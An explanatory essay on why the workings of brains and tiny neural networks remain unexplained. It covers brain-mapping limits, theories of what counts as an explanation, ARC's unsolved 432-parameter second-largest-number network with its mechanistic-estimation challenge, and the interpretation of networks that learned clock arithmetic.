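# Why the defining characteristics of human brains and small neural networks remain unknown

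## What is measured, what people want to know, and what counts as an explanation

A neural network is a system of many simple units that pass signals to one another, and its behaviour depends on how strongly each unit affects the others. Brains are biological neural networks. Artificial ones are mathematics run on a computer, and most of today's artificial intelligence, from image recognition to chatbots, is built from them. Researchers can see some of what happens inside a brain and everything that happens inside an artificial network, but they often cannot explain how a particular network produces its behaviour. This is true even of some artificial networks small enough to print on a single page. Researchers may also disagree about what evidence would show whether a network understands, reasons or experiences anything.

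### Inside an artificial network

A unit in an artificial network takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and puts the total through a simple fixed function. One common function replaces negative totals with zero. For two inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂ that gives

*a* = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*)

The result *a* is the unit's activation, and it changes with the input. The numbers *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are parameters (people often call all of them weights), and they stay fixed while the network is in use. If *w*₁ is 1, *w*₂ is −1 and *b* is 0, we can completely explain a one-unit network by saying that its activation is the amount by which *x*₁ exceeds *x*₂, or zero if it doesn't.

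Larger networks feed the activations of some units into others. In a feed-forward network, signals run from input to output with no loops. In a recurrent network, units feed back into themselves or each other from one time step to the next, so earlier inputs can affect how the network handles later ones.

Training, rather than a person, sets the weights of a large network. The weights start at random values. The computer runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are using a formula called the loss, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The new weights are θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is all the parameters together, ∇L is the direction in which the loss L rises fastest, and η is the step size. The computer repeats this process thousands or millions of times.

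The network's design, the data, the loss and the updating rule (with its settings and starting values) therefore determine the whole training process. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out how unusual this is for a science. Researchers know the equations of motion from the start, and they can record every weight and activation at every moment, then change one thing and run the process again. The paper argues that the obstacle to understanding is the complexity of the process rather than any difficulty in observing it.

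### Inside a brain

A neuron is a cell that receives signals on branching fibres called dendrites and sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, along another fibre, the axon. Where an axon meets another neuron, there is usually a synapse, a tiny junction where the sending cell releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more likely to spike (an excitatory synapse) or less likely (an inhibitory one). Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, which is why people compare them to weights, though the comparison is loose because a synapse is a living structure with many working parts rather than a single number.

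The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have its complete connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. The usual figure for a human is 86 billion neurons, with roughly 100 trillion synapses, according to Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025). The neuron count is disputed. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) compared the existing studies and concluded that the true number could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025) defended the usual figure, which comes from a technique that turns brain tissue into a uniform soup and counts the cell nuclei in samples of it.

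Electron microscopy gives the most detailed images of human brain wiring. *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) describes about one cubic millimetre of cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Surgeons had removed it from a 45-year-old woman with epilepsy to reach diseased tissue underneath. The team cut the sample into 5,019 slices, each about 34 millionths of a millimetre thick, and imaged each one. The sample contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the images take up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes).

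Software did most of the tracing, and where people checked by hand, it had missed 11% of the excitatory synapses and 35% of the inhibitory ones. In the version of the map that the team used, cleaning up a single neuron took about 760 corrections on average, and the team calls it infeasible for one laboratory to proofread the whole block. A human brain is about a million times larger than the block. *On human nanoscale synaptome*, a 2024 paper on the storage problem, estimates that storing the data for 500 cubic millimetres would take an exabyte, or a thousand petabytes. Because the tissue is dead, the map shows which cells touch but not the signals that once passed between them.

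Researchers need electrodes to record neural signals, and in people they usually place them in patients who are having brain surgery anyway. Each contact on the brain's surface picks up the combined activity of thousands of neurons. A newer device, the Neuropixels probe, goes into the tissue and distinguishes the activity of individual cells. *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex* (2023) used it to record hundreds of neurons while people listened to sentences. The probe is 0.07 millimetres wide and has 960 contacts, of which 384 served as recording channels in *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans* (2024). In that study, the clinical plan for the operation determined where the probe went in. Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow*, report that only a few American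 centres had published such recordings, and add six patients from the United Kingdom.

Only scanners cover the whole living brain in healthy people. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow and oxygen, which lag seconds behind the spikes, and each point in an ordinary fMRI image averages over at least as much tissue as the entire block that Shapson-Coe and colleagues sliced up. Human data therefore cover the whole living brain in low detail, a few hundred living cells in high detail, or dead tissue in even higher detail, and nobody has all three for the same piece of brain.

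### Understanding, reasoning, experience

Most of the argument is about understanding, reasoning and experience. A system *understands* something if it has information about that thing, and changing the information would change the system's behaviour to match. A system *reasons* if it reaches an answer through intermediate results, with later ones building on earlier ones, and can do this on problems that are new to it. A system has *experience*, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, if there is something it is like to be that system. For example, an animal has experience if it feels pain as well as pulling away from what causes it.

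Many people would require more than these modest definitions before using the words "understand" or "reason", but an experiment could at least show that a given system doesn't meet them. The definition of experience can't be tested this way, because it gives the meaning of the word without specifying what to measure.

The answer to such questions depends on the kind of description one wants. In a 1982 book, the British neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels of description that researchers still use to study both brains and artificial networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives them as what problem a system solves (the "computational" level), how it solves it (the "algorithmic" level), and how the system is physically built (the "implementational" level). A shop till, for example, adds prices, does so digit by digit with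 carrying, and uses cogs or a chip to do it. Knowing one of these doesn't settle the other two. Marr's favourite example, which *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) borrows, was bird flight. Someone could study feathers for a long time without learning why wings have the shape they do, because the answer lies in aerodynamics.

People who ignore the levels end up in disputes that are partly not real disagreements. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm*, which studies networks that learned clock arithmetic, suggests that earlier teams disagreed about such networks partly because they were comparing descriptions at different levels. But the scheme has weaknesses. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that neural networks blur the line between procedure and physical parts. A network's weights are both, whereas a till's method of adding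 can be separated from its cogs.

A complete description is also easy to produce, at least for an artificial network, by writing out every multiplication and addition that the network performs on a given input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls this the straightforward explanation. It is always available and amounts to a formal proof that this input yields this output, but it doesn't help the reader understand the network.

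So an explanation has to do something that the trace doesn't. Chirimuuta (2018), in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, uses the philosopher Henk de Regt's criterion that scientists find a theory intelligible when they can tell roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. The one-unit network above meets this criterion, because we can see without calculating that it gives zero whenever *x*₂ is the larger number.

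A more accurate model can be harder to understand. Chirimuuta's main example is devices that read signals in the brain's motor cortex and use them to move a cursor or a robotic arm. For nearly three decades engineers relied on a simple model in which each neuron has a preferred direction of movement and fires less the further the intended movement departs from it, with the preferred directions spread evenly over all directions. The model was easy to understand and worked surprisingly well, though neuroscientists now think those assumptions are false. More recent decoders predict better, but Chirimuuta argues that scientists learn less from them about what the neurons are doing.

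Most researchers on artificial networks want a *mechanistic explanation*, an account of which steps a system carries out and which parts carry them out. Such an explanation combines Marr's lower two levels. Simon and colleagues note that the field has no shared formal definition of the term.

### A short recipe with a long result

Neuroscientists sometimes offer building as a practical test of understanding instead, but people routinely build artificial networks without understanding them. One version of the test, which the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre in London used to head a collection of researchers' views, is that you have understood the brain when you can build one.

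*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) points out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students come to understand those lines perfectly well. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording felt that neither they nor anyone they knew could say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

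They attribute this to compressibility. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, yet three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable. Nobody has such a list for the board game Go, where any small set of rules would leave out a great deal of information about how to play better. Classifying photographs seems more like Go. Engineers had shrunk networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, but could not easily get below about 100,000 parameters, and the smaller networks were no easier to interpret.

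Lillicrap and Kording think the reason is that the world is full of facts that can't be derived from any principle. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and the people holding them tend to be children or clowns. A system that knows this has to store it, along with similar facts about the other 30,000 or so categories of object that people can tell apart, and the megabyte or more of information that they know about their own language. A short description of such a system would have to leave out most of this, so it would not describe a system that works.

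Lillicrap and Kording then turn to brains. The human genome holds at most 6 billion bits, many of them redundant, and it has to set up both the anatomy and the learning rules. The brain has 100 trillion synapses. Even at one bit per synapse, a list of them would be more than 16,000 times as long as the genome, so the genome cannot be such a list. It can, however, contain rules for how the brain develops and learns. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that these rules may be far easier to understand than the resulting brain, and that neuroscience should ask how the brain learns to work before it asks how the brain works.

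Running the same training code on the same data from the same random starting values, with nothing else left to chance, produces the same network, weight for weight. But that is an exact calculation, which de Regt's criterion says a person who understands can do without. Reading the code without running it reveals little about the network. The same hundred lines will produce a network for dog breeds or one for X-rays, depending on the training pictures, and the updating rule is the same for both. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say of the people who design the training that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

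The recipe is still useful, because someone who knows it can build a variant, adapt it to a new problem, and often guess how a design change will affect performance. Someone with only the finished weights can do little beyond the original task. Lillicrap and Kording prize this kind of knowledge, and their argument seems strong as advice on where neuroscience should focus its effort. But knowing the recipe doesn't help someone find out whether a particular network recognises cats by their ears or by the sofa in the background.

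The complexity of the world also doesn't explain why networks trained on very simple tasks can be hard to understand. For example, no one has yet fully explained a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number in a short list. Some of the difficulty must come from how training arrives at its solutions.

Lillicrap and Kording hedge their conclusion. They say that someone may yet find an intermediate language that describes trained networks compactly, and that brains may be more modular than artificial networks and so easier to describe. They also say that a compact description may be impossible, in which case they would like to see a proof.

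### Is the mystery overstated?

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni thinks it is a mistake to talk this way. In his 2016 talk *What does it mean to 'understand' what a neural network is doing?*, he called this the "mysterian" view and found it surprising, because the people who profess it know an enormous amount about the systems they study. He also found it troubling, since anyone who believed it would have little reason to expect progress. He advised sidestepping questions about what information a network contains and working on architectures and algorithms. Lillicrap and Kording recommend something similar, but they base this on the ignorance that Yarkoni doubts.

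A longer version, *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?* (Yarkoni, 2018), followed two years later. It distinguishes what scientists know together from what any one of them can hold in mind. If they now knew a thousandth of all there is to know about the brain, and that knowledge grew by 3.5% a year, they would know all of it in 200 years. But nobody would notice, because no one person could hold it all in mind, and individual neuroscientists would still say that they didn't understand the brain.

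Yarkoni adds that some questions have no answer of the kind people want. For example, researchers keep asking for the core function of the default mode network, a set of brain regions that become more active when people lie in a scanner with nothing to do. He argues that they either already have the answer (it supports the kinds of thinking people do when left alone) or will never get one, because the "network" is a pattern found by a certain way of measuring, and the many mechanisms that produce it share no single function.

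This criticism is fair for much of neuroscience. Wanting an explanation is not evidence that one exists, and requiring it to be simple enough for one person to understand reflects the limits of human understanding. The criticism is less convincing as a general diagnosis. "What is the core function of this region?" may well be a bad question, but "What steps does this 432-parameter network go through to find the second-largest number?" seems like a good one, and no published work fully answers it.

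Simon and colleagues are a different kind of optimist. They accept that current understanding is primitive but predict that a theory will come, which they call learning mechanics, by analogy with the mechanics of physics. Some of their evidence comes from simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, and some from regularities in full-sized systems. A large model's error falls along a smooth curve as its size and training data grow, and engineers who scale a design in the right way can find the best step size η on a small network and reuse it on a large one. There are also signs that different designs converge, since image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. In reply to the objection that decades of effort have yielded no theory, they argue that major sciences usually took several decades and that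 large networks worth measuring are recent.

Lillicrap and Kording rejected the analogy with physics. Nobody can follow every atom in a gas, but temperature and pressure can summarise its overall state because the atoms are all alike and soon lose any trace of their past. Each neuron in a brain, however, may be unique, with a history that goes back to birth.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Learning mechanics is meant to be a theory of training and of coarse averages, and its proponents say that on its own it will be too low-level to settle what a network's internal states mean. They already have a fair case for the averages, although no theory can yet predict the exact shape of those smooth curves from first principles. Their own evidence suggests looking to the data to explain what a particular network has learned, because if networks with different designs learn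 the same thing, the pictures they were trained on probably mattered more than the design.

### Four ways of not knowing

"We don't know how it works" can describe several kinds of ignorance, which call for different remedies. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience publication, lists three conditions for understanding the brain: the amount to know is finite, instruments can measure it, and people can make sense of the data. These conditions cover two kinds of ignorance, but there are at least two more, and all four apply to the human brain.

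The simplest kind of unknown is something nobody has measured, such as the number of neurons in a human brain or almost all of its wiring. Better instruments and more money help. In an artificial network, researchers can quickly obtain any missing number, so a lack of measurement never explains an unknown for long.

We can also know the exact value of every parameter in a network and still have no short explanation of what it does. More measurement doesn't help in this case. A short explanation may exist that nobody has found, or there may be none, and both views remain tenable until someone finds one or proves that none exists.

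The opposite problem is having too many explanations. Two researchers may describe the same network as following different procedures, with both descriptions fitting its outputs and passing every experiment the researchers agreed on beforehand. This case lacks *identifiability*, the property that only one explanation passes the tests. New data may rule out one of the descriptions. But if both pass because the tests are too weak to tell them apart, researchers have to debate what an explanation should be before they can use experiments to choose between them.

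Finally, there may be no agreed test for whether a system has the property. Experience is the clearest case, because people disagree about which of Marr's levels it depends on. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposed framework for assessing consciousness in AI systems, keeps Marr's upper two levels but divides the physical one into three: the system's internal causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's interactions with its surroundings. If a computer carried out exactly the same procedure as somebody's brain, a person who thinks carrying out the procedure is enough for experience would say the computer has it, while a person who thinks experience requires a living body would say it doesn't. They could still agree on every measurement made of either system.

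## Networks of 10, 32 and 432 parameters that find the second-largest number

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to check whether AI systems are safe, published a collection of tiny networks as a challenge to other researchers. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each performs a simple task, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. ARC's *AlgZoo* reports that the largest network its researchers more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 parameters but could not explain it.

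Other teams had already tried to explain small networks completely, including some that learned clock arithmetic, but ARC thinks the field is not close to completely explaining the networks in ARC's collection. Chatbots can easily do the tasks these tiny networks do, so ARC regards explaining the networks as practically a precondition for fully explaining a chatbot.

### The task and the network

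The networks that ARC has studied longest are recurrent. They read a list of numbers one at a time and then give the position of the second-largest. A network with *d* units that reads *n* numbers follows two equations:

*h*ₜ = max(0, *Ax*ₜ + *Bh*ₜ₋₁)

*y* = *Ch*ₙ

Here *x*ₜ is the number at position *t*, and *h*ₜ is the list of the units' activations after the network reads *x*ₜ. The activations start at zero, and the max applies to each unit separately. *A* contains the *d* weights from the input to the units, *B* the *d* × *d* weights from the units to one another, and *C* the *n* × *d* weights from the units to the outputs. Each position in the list has one output, and the network's answer is the position with the highest output.

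With *d* units and *n* numbers, the parameter count is therefore *d* + *d*² + *nd*. Two units and two numbers give 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 parameters, four units and three numbers give 4 + 16 + 12 = 32, and sixteen units and ten numbers give 16 + 256 + 160 = 432.

ARC built a version of the smallest network by hand. Its input weights *A* are 1 and −1. The rows of *B* are (−1, 1) and (1, −1), and the rows of *C* are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Suppose the list is (3, 1). After the first number, the units' totals are 3 and −3, so the activations are (3, 0). For the second number, the first unit's total is −3 + 1 = −2 and the second unit's is 3 − 1 = 2, so the activations become (0, 2). The outputs are 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2. The second output is higher, which is correct because the second-largest number, 1, is in the second position.

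This works for any two numbers. After the first step, one unit holds *x*₁ if *x*₁ is positive and the other holds −*x*₁ if *x*₁ is negative, so the first minus the second is always *x*₁. After the second step, the units hold the amount by which *x*₂ exceeds *x*₁ and the amount by which *x*₁ exceeds *x*₂, one of which is always zero. The outputs are *x*₂ − *x*₁ and *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the higher one marks the smaller number.

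Training doesn't produce such tidy weights. ARC wanted to know why the trained networks are usually right when the numbers are drawn at random from the standard normal distribution, a bell curve centred on zero.

### An explanation as an estimate

People usually measure a network's accuracy by sampling, which means running it on many random lists and counting the correct answers. This gives a figure but no reason for it. Because the word "explanation" is vague, ARC asks instead for something it can score, a *mechanistic estimate*. This is an accuracy figure that someone deduces from the weights without running the network on samples. For a network that chooses among ten positions, "10%" counts as a mechanistic estimate because blind guessing would be right that often, but it's a very crude one.

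ARC uses "deduces" in a strict sense, as an example in its *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows. Suppose a network takes strings of *n* binary digits, and a simple argument from the weights suggests that its average output is 0. Someone runs it on a hundred strings and gets 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimate can take into account only that those hundred strings give 1, so it would be 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero for long strings. A higher estimate would require a reason why the other strings should behave the same way.

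ARC scores mechanistic estimates in two ways. The more practical one compares the mean squared error (the average squared difference from the true value) of the estimate with that of sampling, using the same amount of computation for each. For sampling, this error is the variance of the network's output divided by the number of runs.

The other way, *surprise accounting*, measures coincidences in bits. A yes-or-no check on the weights that could have gone either way counts as one bit. Finding that two numbers agree to within one part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits, because 2,048 is 2¹¹. The total is the bits for everything the explanation had to check, plus the bits of surprise that remain about the network's accuracy given the explanation. Some surprise is acceptable, because training selected these weights from a vast number of possibilities. ARC therefore considers a network fully understood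 when the total is no more than the number of bits of selection that training performed.

### Ten parameters

The trained ten-parameter network is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. To explain this, ARC first rescales the network so that its two input weights are exactly 1 and −1, as in the hand-built network. Rescaling doesn't change the outputs, because max(0, 2*z*) is 2 max(0, *z*), so doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones cancel out. The other eight weights then have the same signs as the hand-built ones, but not the same sizes.

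Each unit is either off, with an activation of zero, or on, in which case it passes its total along unchanged. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so the second output minus the first is

Δ = *a*₁*x*₁ − *a*₂*x*₂

for some fixed *a*₁ and *a*₂. If every pair of inputs is a point on a plane, the places where a unit switches are rays from the origin. They cut the plane into six wedges, each with its own *a*₁ and *a*₂, and ARC can prove from the signs and rough sizes of the weights that both are positive in every wedge. The network is right when Δ is positive for *x*₁ > *x*₂ and negative for *x*₁ < *x*₂.

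In four of the wedges, knowing which of *a*₁ and *a*₂ is larger is enough to prove that the network is always right. The other two wedges contain the line *x*₁ = *x*₂, where the correct answer changes. There the network would be perfect only if *a*₁ and *a*₂ were equal, and they agree to within about one part in 2,048. The network therefore changes its answer along a line tilted very slightly from the correct one, and it is wrong for points between the two lines. The bell curve spreads the points evenly in all directions, so the chance that a point lands in this sliver is the sliver's share of a full circle, about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the error rate ARC measured by running the network.

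The estimate took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. For the surprise accounting, ARC checked the signs of all ten weights and whether each of the four weights in *B* was larger or smaller than 1 in size, which makes 14 bits. Comparing *a*₁ with *a*₂ in four wedges adds 4 bits, and the two near-equalities add 11 bits each. After these roughly 40 bits, the equivalent of about a one-in-a-trillion coincidence, almost nothing about the accuracy remains surprising.

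ARC is fairly comfortable calling this a full understanding. But the comparison behind that judgement is less rigorous than the rest of the analysis, because nobody has measured how many bits of selection training performed. ARC argues that 40 bits is plausible, since training probably had to make those two pairs of numbers nearly equal. The only firm upper limit is the storage the weights need, which is 320 bits at the usual 32 bits per weight.

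### Why checking every case stops working

The brute-force method of checking each wedge fails for networks that run for more steps. Each time the network reads another number, the switching points of its units can cut the existing regions into smaller ones, so the number of regions grows exponentially. In the 432-parameter network, 16 units are on or off at each of ten steps, which allows up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, a number with 49 digits. Most of these can never occur, but even a tiny fraction would be too many to check. At 32 bits each, the weights take up 13,824 bits. If checking each region takes one bit, an explanation that covers more than 13,824 regions contains more coincidences than the weights have bits, so it is no better than a list of the weights. The computing time grows in the same way, so sampling soon requires far less computation.

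ARC thinks even the 32-parameter network, which is right 98.5% of the time, is too deep for pure brute force to count as an adequate explanation. But the network is approximately symmetrical, so one calculation can replace several if the analyst accepts a small error. ARC produced two estimates that exploit different symmetries and use different amounts of computing, and it roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. It believes it more or less fully understands the network, but considers this less clear than for the ten-parameter one. ARC also used the analysis to build an improved network by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

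### The 432-parameter network

The 432-parameter network is right 95.3% of the time on lists of ten numbers. Here ARC looked for units whose activations mean something recognisable. After rescaling, it found that units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other fourteen. Each time the network reads a number, they change roughly as follows:

new unit 2 = unit 2 + unit 4

new unit 4 = max(0, latest number − unit 2 − unit 4)

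Suppose a list begins 1, 4, 2. Units 2 and 4 hold (0, 1) after the first number, (1, 3) after the second and (4, 0) after the third. Their sum is always the largest number so far, or zero if there has been no positive number. Unit 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that earlier maximum.

Three more units build on these. Unit 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest number. Unit 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the latest, and unit 1 ignores the one before that. ARC calls a maximum that ignores one number a leave-one-out maximum. These maxima help find the second-largest number because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum, while leaving out any other number changes nothing. In the list 1, 4, 2, leaving out the 4 gives a maximum of 2, and leaving out the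 1 or the 2 gives a maximum of 4.

ARC generalised the idea and hand-built a network that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima. It needs 22 units, six more than the trained network, and is right 99% of the time.

ARC explained five of the trained network's 16 units but got little further. Those five have few strong connections, whereas most of the other eleven connect densely. ARC also could not match most of the trained units to units in the hand-built network, so the trained network may solve the problem differently. The descriptions of the five units are approximate, and ARC has not accounted for the resulting errors, which matter more in more complicated units. As a result, ARC cannot adequately explain why the network is right 95.3% of the time, rather than 90% or 99%.

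ARC therefore challenged others to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy as well as sampling does, using the same amount of computation. It suggested adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many noisy copies, to prevent a lucky guess from winning.

In the comments under the post, one reader found that a simple formula closely fits the activations of units 1, 6, 7 and 8. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another reader replaced every number except the two largest with zero, and the network then made no mistakes. On normal lists, however, silencing almost any unit greatly reduced its accuracy, so the eleven unexplained units also affect its output.

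According to another comment, the activations move along a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights convert the angle on the spiral into a position. A shift about a quarter as large separates lists in which the largest number comes before the second-largest from lists in which it comes after.

ARC replied that the reader seemed to be getting close, and asked for a mechanistic estimate of the accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them while the network runs. The reader returned with a method that uses the pattern of which units are on at each step to reduce the later steps to a single matrix for each pair of positions. This is progress, but the method follows only the two largest numbers and ignores the other eight. The network makes no mistakes when those eight are zero, so its 4.7% error rate must depend on them.

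As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a method that meets the challenge. When ARC announced a contest on a related problem in May, it still described estimation for trained networks as challenging, "even for tiny models".

### Is the standard too strict?

ARC knows what five of this network's 16 units compute, and it has built another network that does the task better. Building that network shows that ARC understands the task, but not how the 16 trained units carry it out. Even if building a system proves that one understands it, the network ARC built has more units and may work differently from the trained one.

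Matching sampling is also a demanding test on such a small network, because sampling takes so little computation. Running the network on a hundred random lists takes fewer than 300,000 multiplications and typically gives its accuracy to within about two percentage points. Ten thousand lists give it to within about 0.2 points. A correct account of the network could easily do worse than sampling simply because it takes longer to compute, so failing the test doesn't prove a lack of understanding. ARC would consider matching sampling here a major research breakthrough, and would consider a full understanding under surprise accounting even harder.

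Published accounts of the network also only partly meet looser standards, such as de Regt's criterion of rough prediction without exact calculation. Unit 4's behavior is easy to predict in this way, because its activation is zero unless the latest number is the largest so far. But no published account lets anyone look at a list of ten numbers and tell roughly whether it is one of the 1 in 21 that the network gets wrong. It seems fair to expect this of someone who claims to understand the network.

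Partial explanations tend to cover the tidy parts of a network and leave out the messy ones. A numerical score also makes it easier to tell whether the omitted parts matter. Here they clearly do, because the tidy explanations describe networks that are right 99% or 100% of the time, and the real network is right less often.

In another respect the standard is weaker than what most people mean by understanding, because it doesn't require any person to understand anything. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC expects that the explanation of a real network may be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use it to produce estimates. ARC accepts that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for this. Someone could therefore meet the challenge without anybody understanding the 432-parameter network, and a good estimate would not rule out rival explanations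 of it.

ARC chose this standard partly because it wants to predict rare behaviour in AI systems. Suppose a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the disaster's probability. Someone who knew from the network's structure that the conditions were independent could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results.

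Behind the standard is a conjecture that ARC calls the *matching sampling principle*. For any network design there should be an estimation procedure, and for any weights an explanation not much longer than the weights, that together satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance / *N*

in about the time that *N* runs of the network would take. The right-hand side is the squared error to expect from *N* samples. The intuition is that if a network's average output differs from what a simple argument predicts, by more than chance allows, then something in its structure must be responsible and an explanation could point to it.

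As stated, the principle allows an explanation that just contains the answer. ARC's full version prevents this by giving the network a second, randomly chosen input and requiring the estimates to be good on average over those inputs. A further version holds that an algorithm that follows the training process could find the explanation in about the time training takes, which would make the principle useful in practice.

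The evidence for the principle so far is that ARC has solved some special cases and no one has found a convincing counterexample. A summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk by ARC's Jacob Hilton, suggests that the principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of networks. It doesn't fully do so yet, because it requires the estimate to be "mechanistic", which ARC says it has not formally defined.

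### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC now wants to start with networks whose weights are still random, estimate their behaviour, and then work out how to update the estimate after each step of training. It compares this plan to a proof by mathematical induction, with the random network as the base case.

In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported success with part of the base case. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain feed-forward network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The paper's method, *cumulant propagation*, estimates the network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them. In a wide layer, each unit adds up many small random contributions, so its total nearly follows a bell curve. If we know the averages, spreads and correlations in one layer, we can estimate them in the next.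 The max step distorts the bell curve, so the method also tracks the most important distortions, such as lopsidedness. These statistics are called cumulants.

For a fixed number of layers, the time ARC's best method needs to reach a given accuracy grows more slowly with width than sampling's does, by a factor equal to the width, so it must be faster once the network is wide enough. In tests on networks with 4 hidden layers of 256 units, ARC's best methods beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. With about as much arithmetic as *N* samples require, the method sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/*N* to within 30%, where sampling would usually find no examples. These figures count arithmetic operations. In running time, the methods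 were often slower than sampling because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the code.

The result doesn't apply to trained networks, because it depends on the bell-curve approximation and the simplest departures from it. Training can make particular, more complicated departures matter much more. ARC suspects that the algorithm could use some kind of advice, which it updates at each training step, to select which departures to track, but ARC hasn't yet shown how. The 432-parameter network is also only 16 units wide and recurrent. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. This allows structure to build up that would be very unlikely in a random feed-forward network, so ARC expects even random recurrent networks to be much harder.

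Even random feed-forward networks are harder to analyze when they are deep. To encourage better methods, ARC started a public contest with the machine-learning competition platform AIcrowd. According to AIcrowd, entrants receive the weights of random networks and must estimate the average activation of each unit in the final layer within a fixed limit on computation. The rules allow sampling, though ARC strongly expected that the best possible methods would not use it.

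The first main phase, in June and July 2026, used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an August 2026 survey of the entrants' write-ups, reports that a purely analytic method that tracked only averages and spreads had about 40 times the squared error of plain sampling. ARC's more elaborate method improved accuracy by a factor of 46 at a depth of 4 layers but only by 1.3 at 32. The write-ups are a selective sample, since most of the leading teams had published nothing.

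Multiplying one formula's answer by roughly 0.992 cuts its squared error to about a third, according to jamesrahenry's *predicting a network without running* (August 2026). Two teams of entrants found almost the same number by trial and error, but nobody has derived it. So there are unexplained regularities even in untrained networks.

For the second phase, AIcrowd made the networks wider and shallower, at 1,024 units and 16 layers, to give cumulant methods a better chance. In September, 504aldo reported in *Everything we tried* that such a method beat sampling by about 200 times on the contest's scoring formula. 504aldo was then ranked around tenth and had the AI model Claude write all the code. The method relies on a table of constants, one for each layer, that 504aldo fitted to eight sample networks, and it is an open question why the pattern behind them holds. In its *Algorithmic contribution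 prize guidelines*, ARC places less value on methods that rely heavily on fine-tuned constants or on sampling, so it may not find the most accurate entry the most informative. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, and no final results had been announced for either phase by early October.

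## Small networks that learn clock arithmetic

On a twelve-hour clock, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Mathematicians call this modular addition and write it (*a* + *b*) mod *n*, the remainder after dividing *a* + *b* by *n*. Small networks can learn it from examples, and the explanation of how they do it is the most thoroughly studied success in research on the insides of networks. The best-known of these networks has more than 200,000 parameters, about 500 times as many as the one ARC could not explain, so size is a poor guide to how hard a network is to understand. It probably helped that the mathematics of clock arithmetic is very old, so researchers could recognise its structure in the networks. Even so, the accepted explanation changed several times between 2023 and 2025.

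### Adding angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the account that later work builds on. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, to add numbers mod 113, using 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. The network soon got those pairs right but did badly on the rest, because it had memorised the training answers. Around the 10,000th pass through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others jumped to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

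Nanda and colleagues found waves throughout the trained network. As an input number increases, the weights attached to it and the activations it produces rise and fall regularly, mostly at just five frequencies. From this they inferred a procedure that the network carries out for each frequency *f*:

1. Turn each input into a point on a circle. The number *a* goes at the angle 2π*fa*/*n*, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine.
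2. Add the two angles, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. Score every possible answer *k* by cos(2π*f*(*k* − *a* − *b*)/*n*), and add up the scores from all the frequencies.

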